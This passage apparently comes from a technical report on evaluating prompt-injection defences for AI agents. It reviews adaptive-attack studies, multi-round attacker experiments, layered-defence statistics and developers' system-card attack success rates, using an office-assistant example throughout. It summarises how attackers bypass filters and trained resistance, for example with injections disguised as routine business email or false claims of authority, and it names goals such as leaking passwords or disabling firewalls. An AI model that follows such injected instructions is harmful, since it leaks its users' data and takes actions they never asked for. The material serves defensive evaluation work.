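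Testing with a better attacker can provide more evidence than testing with more prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one. If that campaign fails once, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign had a 90% chance against both models, its failure would provide no evidence either way.

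### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; later published at USENIX Security 2026) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to the defence they face. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

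The researchers used four types of attacker: gradient-based optimisation (which uses a model's internals), reinforcement learning, automated search, and people. For each defence, they chose the types they thought most likely to succeed.

They tested seven of the defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario. Two of the seven change the prompt: Spotlighting marks off part of the text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Four are runtime filters. The seventh, MELON, runs the agent again without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The table gives the ASR as a share of scenarios. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary user tasks the agent finished when it was not under attack.

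| Defence | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
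| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of the filters and in 71% against PIGuard. The rates for Protect AI's detector leave out some attacker goals, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of how a 0% attack success rate can mislead. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence, yet the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model. Part of the difference is that the standard attack had one try per scenario, while the search had up to 800. But the search rarely needed that many. Its successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro behind a filter took a median of 21 to 46 queries, depending on the filter.

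The other five defences did no better:

- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo. Search raised it to 96%.
- StruQ, another training method, failed in every case against reinforcement learning.
- Circuit Breakers, which trains models against jailbreaks, had an ASR of 100% against reinforcement learning.
- RPO, a prompt tuned to prevent jailbreaks, had an ASR of 98% against reinforcement learning and 96% against the gradient-based attacker.
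- Data Sentinel, a detector that had reported almost no missed attacks, failed every time. The reinforcement-learning attacker got the model to perform the injected task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed eight defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each defence.

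### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The competitors beat every challenge, although nobody told them which defences were in place. Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, while at least one person succeeded in each.

This compares a crowd with a single run of an automated search, which might have done better with several independent runs. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Automated attackers have also improved since then, and OpenAI's GPT-Red far outdid human testers on a different set of scenarios.

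The 100% figure also doesn't show how much harder a defence can make an attack. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, compared with 0.4% when MELON defended it. But rates per submission are hard to interpret because they depend on who takes part and how hard they try. In the Prompt Guard challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter on (23.8%) than off (9.3%), though the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

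CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports a similar result from a larger competition with more models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on each. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

### What the study supports about stacking filters

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets and fed each filter's confidence score and verdict back to the search. An outsider would rarely have these advantages, and someone who emails the office assistant would usually see, at most, whether it replied. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since trained models that resist injection much better.

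The researchers left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, such as CaMeL, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study therefore gives strong evidence against relying on a filter or a careful prompt, but little about defences that limit what an agent can do.

Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks still worked "even when multiple guardrails are combined", but they evaluated the defences one at a time and give no success rates for any combination of filters. The closest evidence comes from tests that put a filter in front of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist injections. The search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios against that model alone, 94% with Protect AI's detector, 95% with Prompt Guard, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. PIGuard lowered the success rate by a third, but it also cut the share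 of tasks completed from 73% to 38%. These results show that a determined attacker can often beat a trained model and a filter together, but they don't establish how two filters would perform.

*DefenseComposer* (November 2026) tested stacks of defences on an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. When another language model tailored its attacks to the whole stack, they succeeded 8% of the time against one pair of defences and 11% against another. Tailored attacks also succeeded 8% of the time against a stack of four defences, so the extra layers brought no measurable benefit over the better pair, and the full stack made the agent less useful. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details. Stacking can help, but a test with fixed attacks greatly exaggerates how much. A stronger attacker might also succeed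 more than 11% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to add and still block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. In their own results, this seems to depend on the filter. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the success rate of the standard attack from 30% to zero, but Prompt Guard cut it only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%. Prompt Guard 2 did much better in Meta's own test on AgentDojo, so the result probably also depends on the threshold and the choice of attacks. A filter could be worth adding to the office assistant to block crude mass mailings, provided the company has tested it on such mail and doesn't rely on it to stop targeted attacks.

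### Success over fifteen rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) measures how much an attacker gains by learning from its failures. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as assessing a vendor or keeping a previous user's password secret. One language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers its earlier attempts and the replies, but the defender starts afresh each round, like an assistant that handles every email in a new session.

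Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests in total. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

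A test with a single round would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save on computing costs. Jain and colleagues give slightly higher final rates in their conference abstract, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%.

More tries alone don't explain the increase. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers given 15 tries won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when they couldn't. The true success rate without that record could still be as high as about 10%, but the difference between the two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

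Memory also helps the defender. When the defending model had access to a memory of earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate over 54 contests fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. A monitor that keeps a record of yesterday's suspicious email might therefore protect the office assistant better than one that checks each message alone.

Results varied widely between scenarios, which the overall rates don't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model and scenario, Opus gave away the previous user's password in 30, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. When the attacker claimed false authority to get a research paper accepted, the attack succeeded 26 times against Gemini and never against Opus. By the method that Jain and colleagues use, Opus's true rate in that scenario could still be as high as 6%.

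Some tests recorded no successful attacks because of how they were scored. In a scenario about confidential vendor assessments, the main check found no successful attacks in 45 contests. A broader check that searched each full answer found protected text in 24 of them, though in some cases the model may only have repeated text that the attacker had supplied.

Recorded attacks were a poor substitute for a live attacker. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, which worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally succeeded against, but in only 12% against the other two models. CAISI found that attacks that had succeeded against more robust models were likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A replay of attacks collected on a weaker model is therefore an easy test for an assistant to pass.

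Most comparisons in the main experiment rested on only five contests each, and the attacking models sometimes refused to write attacks that a person would try. The defending models also had no tools, runtime filters or action checks. The rates therefore describe the models' own resistance, and a complete assistant could be safer or more exposed.

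## Measuring the layers together

A company has to test the filter, the model and the action check together to find out how safe the complete assistant is. It also has to test each layer separately, because a single result for the whole assistant doesn't show which layer stopped the attacks or whether the company could remove one.

### Which combinations to test

In a sound design, the tester runs the same attacks and harmless tasks under several set-ups: no added defences, each layer alone, all the layers, and all but one. Three layers give eight set-ups, which is every possible combination, while five give 12 of the 32 possible.

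Testing a layer alone measures what it can do, but not what it adds to the other layers. To measure that, testers can remove it from the full set and count how many more attacks get through. Suppose the office assistant's filter stops half of all hostile emails on its own. If the model already resists that same half, removing the filter would let no more attacks through, and the employee would no longer get its false alarms.

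Each set-up needs five scores:

- the attack success rate (ASR), as a share of attempts and as a share of scenarios
- the share of harmless tasks that the assistant completes
- false alarms, which need their own count because the assistant may still finish a task after an interruption, or fail one without any alarm
- the delay, both in a typical case and in a slow one
- the cost, including the time that staff spend on approvals

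A developer can't switch off a model's trained resistance, so the set-up with no added defences measures the model alone. To measure the action check alone, the tester can send it crafted tool calls, as described earlier.

Testing eight set-ups against 1,000 attacks, five times each, would take 40,000 runs. If the filter and the check can record their verdicts without blocking anything, 5,000 runs are enough, because each run shows which layers would have stopped the attack. This works only for fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker responds to what each layer blocks, so it has to be run separately against each set-up. If its attacks are developed only against the undefended model, the combined layers will look stronger than they are.

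### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks on each of the assistant's layers separately. The filter misses 10% of the attacks, the model follows 5%, and the action check passes 20% of the tool calls that the attacks are meant to produce. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that beat all three is:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Independence means that an attack that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to fool the model or pass the check. Real attacks often break this assumption. The email asking for a contract to go to the supplier's new lawyers has nothing for a filter to flag, gives the model a believable reason, and leads to a message that looks like ordinary business. Suppose the model follows 40% of the attacks that the filter misses, and the check passes half of the resulting calls:

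0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.02, or 2%

The combined rate is 20 times higher, yet the separate tests could give the same results in both cases.

| Attacks remaining | Independent failures | Linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the filter | 100 | 100 |
| Followed by the model | 5 | 40 |
| Passed by the action check | 1 | 20 |

With linked failures, the model follows 40 of the 100 attacks that the filter misses but might follow only 10 of the 900 that it catches. The total is 50 in 1,000, the same 5% that the tester measured for the model alone. The check could pass 20 of the 40 calls from attacks that got past both the filter and the model, and 180 of the other 960, which gives the same overall 20%.

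An attack has to beat every layer, so the combined ASR can't exceed the lowest rate for any single layer, which is 5% here. It could be anywhere from zero to 5%, and only testing the layers together can narrow that range. The test also has to be large. If the true rate were 2%, a test of 100 attacks would record no successes about 13% of the time, and a team could easily mistake the true rate for 0.1%.

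A company can predict the drawbacks of another layer fairly well, but not how much protection it will add. If the filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless tasks and the check wrongly stops 2%, together they wrongly stop between 2% and 3%, depending on how much they overlap. The delays from each layer mostly add up.

### Eight combinations in a retrieval chatbot

Ahmed and colleagues published results for all eight combinations of three layers. Their chatbot answers customers' questions from a store of 500 documents. It takes no actions through tools, so it has no action check. Its layers are:

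- an input screen, which checks the user's message
- context rules, which label each piece of text by its source, tell the model not to take orders from retrieved documents, and scan those documents for known attack phrases
- an answer audit, which checks the reply for signs that an attack has worked, such as text copied from the system prompt

The table gives the ASR as a share of 284 direct and indirect test attacks, and the false positive rate as a share of 224 harmless questions. Both are averages over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The middle column shows what the ASR would be if the layers failed independently. For example, the input screen lets through 44.2/71.4, or 62%, of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Multiplying such shares gives the estimate for each combination.

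| Layers in use | Measured ASR | ASR if independent | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – | 0% |
| Input screen | 44.2% | – | 5.1% |
| Context rules | 51.8% | – | 1.3% |
| Answer audit | 38.6% | – | 6.7% |
| Screen and rules | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| Screen and audit | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Rules and audit | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

The three layers together stopped more attacks than would be expected if each missed attacks independently, probably because they specialise. The context rules scan only the documents, which the input screen never checks, so each can stop attacks that the other cannot.

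The results also show why a team should test the full set of layers with one removed at a time. The context rules were the weakest layer when used alone, cutting the ASR by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 27.2 for the input screen. But removing the rules from the full set raised the ASR by 15.4 points, while removing the screen raised it by only 11.1. If a team could use only two layers and chose the two that performed best alone, the screen and the audit, its ASR would be 26.7%. With the rules and the audit, it would be 22.4%.

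Two of the conclusions Ahmed and colleagues draw don't follow from their figures. One is that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects. The three separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points, but the combined reduction is 60.1. It could not have exceeded 79.6, because the rate was only 71.4% to begin with.

They also report fewer false positives for the full set than for the input screen alone. Adding layers can't release a question that the screen has already stopped, so the full set's rate should be at least the screen's 5.1%. They attribute the drop to the context rules removing attacks before the audit examines the answers, but harmless questions contain no attacks to remove. Both pairs that include the audit have rates of around 7%, which is probably a better estimate of the full set's rate.

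The layers typically add 61.2 milliseconds, of which the audit takes 29.2, the screen 20.5 and the rules 11.5. In the slowest 5% of cases, they add more than 97.4 milliseconds.

The 11.3% is probably too low an estimate for a real deployment. The attacks were fixed, and most are reworded versions of others in the collection. Ahmed and colleagues don't mention keeping versions of the same attack together when they split the collection, so the screen's classifier may have trained on close variants of the test attacks. Even so, 32 attacks got past all three layers. Twelve of them used wording that was new to the screen, and eight were hints in retrieved documents rather than explicit commands.

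### A live agent with two layers

*LivePI* tested an agent much more like the office assistant. The researchers installed OpenClaw, an agent program that can run commands and use a person's accounts, on a real virtual machine. They gave it working test accounts for email and group chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The benchmark has 169 attacks with five goals, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox to an outsider or switching off the firewall. The table gives the ASR for each surface (the channel through which the attack arrives) without the added defence.

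| Surface | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

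Every group-chat attack worked on every model, which suggested a fault outside the models. The researchers traced it to OpenClaw, which passed messages from any group member to the model with the same label as messages from the agent's owner. This fault accounts for 15 of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. Correct labels might have stopped many of these attacks, but using a more resistant model would have helped little.

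The totals also depend on the mix of attacks. Email, documents and the tutorial make up 150 of the 169 attacks. If the five surfaces were weighted equally, Opus 4.6 would have an ASR of about 30% instead of 10.7%.

The researchers then added a text filter and an action check to the agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex. The number of successful attacks fell from 46 to zero. They tested the two layers only as a pair, so the result doesn't show how much the filter contributed or whether the action check would have been enough by itself. They also tested the pair with only one model.

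The zero is also less general than it looks. The action check included seven rules that the researchers wrote for the benchmark's resources, such as wallets and firewall settings, and they acknowledge that the defence targets the benchmark's attacks. An attack also counted as stopped if the check sent it to a person for approval. The researchers don't separate these cases from outright blocks, and in the approval studies described earlier, people let many malicious requests through.

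The two layers are also linked, because the action check relies partly on the filter's findings. This helps when the filter detects an attack, but if the filter misses it, the check has one less warning sign and is more likely to miss it too.

To measure the effect on ordinary work, the researchers ran 123 harmless tasks, in which the agent made 899 tool calls. The defence sent eight calls for review and blocked one, so it interrupted 1.0% of calls. It may have interrupted as many as 7.3% of tasks, if each of those nine calls was in a different task. An employee would notice interrupted tasks more than interrupted calls. The researchers didn't compare how many tasks the agent completed with and without the defence.

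### Anthropic's results by surface

Developers publish some of their measurements in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards break down attack success by surface (the kind of environment the agent works in, such as a code editor or web browser), number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on.

VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its February 2026 system card. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without safeguards. The model did much worse when it operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended thinking, a setting that lets it reason at length before acting. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

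If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would need 20 attempts to reach 98%. The measured rate after 200 attempts is lower because every attempt failed in some scenarios, while attacks soon succeeded in others. Anthropic's later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios, and the two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the safeguards probably protected three scenarios where attacks would otherwise have succeeded.

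Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers three surfaces. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. For browser use, Anthropic ran attacks by professional testers, with 10 attempts in each scenario. All results in the table are for models with extended thinking.

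| Surface and model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding** | | | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| **Computer use** | | | | |
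| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| **Browser use** | | | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

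Counting attack successes per attempt or per scenario can reverse a comparison. Opus 5 without safeguards looks safer in coding than in a browser when successes are counted per attempt (0.56% compared with 3.70%), but less safe when they are counted per scenario (32.5% compared with 8.5%). The coding attacker had 20 times as many attempts in each scenario.

For coding and computer use, "safeguards on" means a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. With Opus 4.8, this filter cut the share of successful attempts by 70% in coding but by only 28% in computer use. A company that tested the filter only on coding would therefore greatly overestimate how well it protects a computer-use agent. In two rows of the table, the attacker succeeded in more scenarios with the filter on than off. This is probably due to chance, since the filter is unlikely to have helped the attacker.

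For browser use, the safeguards come from auto mode, which combines the same kind of filter with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With Opus 4.8, about 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded without the safeguards and one succeeded with them. With Opus 5, none succeeded with them. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

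The attacks may also have been out of date. In its next card, in September, Anthropic says that testers developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and that it then applied them to newer models. If the July test used the same attacks, the zero measures how auto mode handles attacks that nobody had designed to beat it. The coding test has a similar limit, since Gray Swan had trained Shade on earlier models. In other ways the coding test favoured the attacker, because Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic notes that a real attacker usually knows the target less well and risks detection with every attempt.

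Anthropic writes that auto mode's filter and classifier act at different points "so that the two layers fail independently". This separation makes it harder for one trick to beat both layers, but it doesn't make their failures statistically independent. The email about the supplier's lawyers could get past both a filter on incoming text and a check on outgoing messages because it looks like normal work. Anthropic gives no browser results for the filter or the classifier alone, so readers can't check the claim. It also doesn't report false alarms, delays, costs or completed harmless tasks alongside these attack rates.

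Earlier cards also included a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly. Such a test would address the problem of dated attacks, but Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the July card.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a failure that testing the layers separately would have missed. Some Claude models have a classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking. When it flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Opus 4.8 is less capable of hacking but much more vulnerable to prompt injection.

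For the September card, Gray Swan repeated the coding test with this classifier switched on. The table gives the ASR per attempt, again with extended thinking.

| Model | Requests answered by Opus 4.8 | ASR without injection filter | ASR with injection filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 95% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Fable 5 | 99% | 9.70% | 2.42% |
| Opus 5 | 57% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.09% |

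Without the injection filter, the ASR for Opus 5 was nearly five times its July level. Sonnet 5, which never handed a request to another model, had almost the same result as before, so the attacks had probably not become much stronger. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of attempts when Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1, but in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The misuse classifier had let those 369 requests through, so they may have contained milder attacks, but the difference is still large.

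Each part worked roughly as intended. The classifier diverted suspicious requests, the newer model resisted injections, and the injection filter caught more than three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded against Fable 5.1. The weakness came from how the parts interacted, and Anthropic writes that it is working on this. A company could create the same problem in the office assistant by sending difficult requests to one model and routine ones to a cheaper model, and would then need to test its defences with both.

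The effect depends on the attacks. On an external benchmark in the same card, attacks succeeded about equally often whether Opus 4.8 answered (one success in 1,653 runs) or Fable 5.1 did (four in 5,471).

The card also corrects a labelling error in results from Gray Swan's earlier tests. The Claude 5 results labelled "without thinking" came from models that were free to think, because the default setting had changed. This small configuration difference went unnoticed through several system cards, which is a good reason for testers to record the exact settings of every run.

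### Why developers' figures can't be ranked

The closest thing to a common test is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions, selecting ones that worked on several models. In the July version, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer.

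By September, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%, and the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 9.2%. The gap between Claude and the other models is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference in resistance to these attacks. But the rate for Opus 5 changed so much within two months that small differences between scores from different versions of the benchmark are of very little use to a buyer.

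Even on a shared benchmark, not all models are tested under the same conditions. The competitors had attacked some models directly, and attacks tailored to a model work better on it. Anthropic therefore warned in July that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable, and in September it left out models that had been targets. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection filters but tested the others through their public services, which may include such filters. If they do, the comparison understates Claude's advantage.

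Figures from developers' own tests differ much more. OpenAI reports an average failure rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol on indirect injections. Anthropic reports 0.56% for Opus 5 against an attacker trained on 40 coding scenarios, and Google DeepMind reports 6.2% for Gemini 2.5 with a warning in the prompt, in one scenario about a passport number. Ranking these percentages would mostly reflect differences between the tests, which also use different units.

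Even one developer's models can't be ranked in a single order of resistance. In the July card, Mythos 5 was more resistant than Sonnet 5 in computer use without safeguards (0.82% of attempts succeeded, compared with 2.25%), but far less resistant in a browser (29.7%, compared with 0.93%). The cards also don't form a reliable series over time. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in the February coding test, while the later Opus 4.8 had an ASR of 7.03% in July. Either the newer model was easier to fool or the attacks had improved, but the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which. Models also change faster than buyers can evaluate them. Anthropic announced the next version of Fable in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) only ten weeks after the September card.

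For the office assistant, the most relevant published results cover agents that use tools such as email. In the September version of the external benchmark, Fable 5.1's ASR within 15 attempts was 0.0% in these scenarios, compared with 4.1% when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, though, so the company would still have to test its own mailbox, filter and payment rules against an adaptive attacker.
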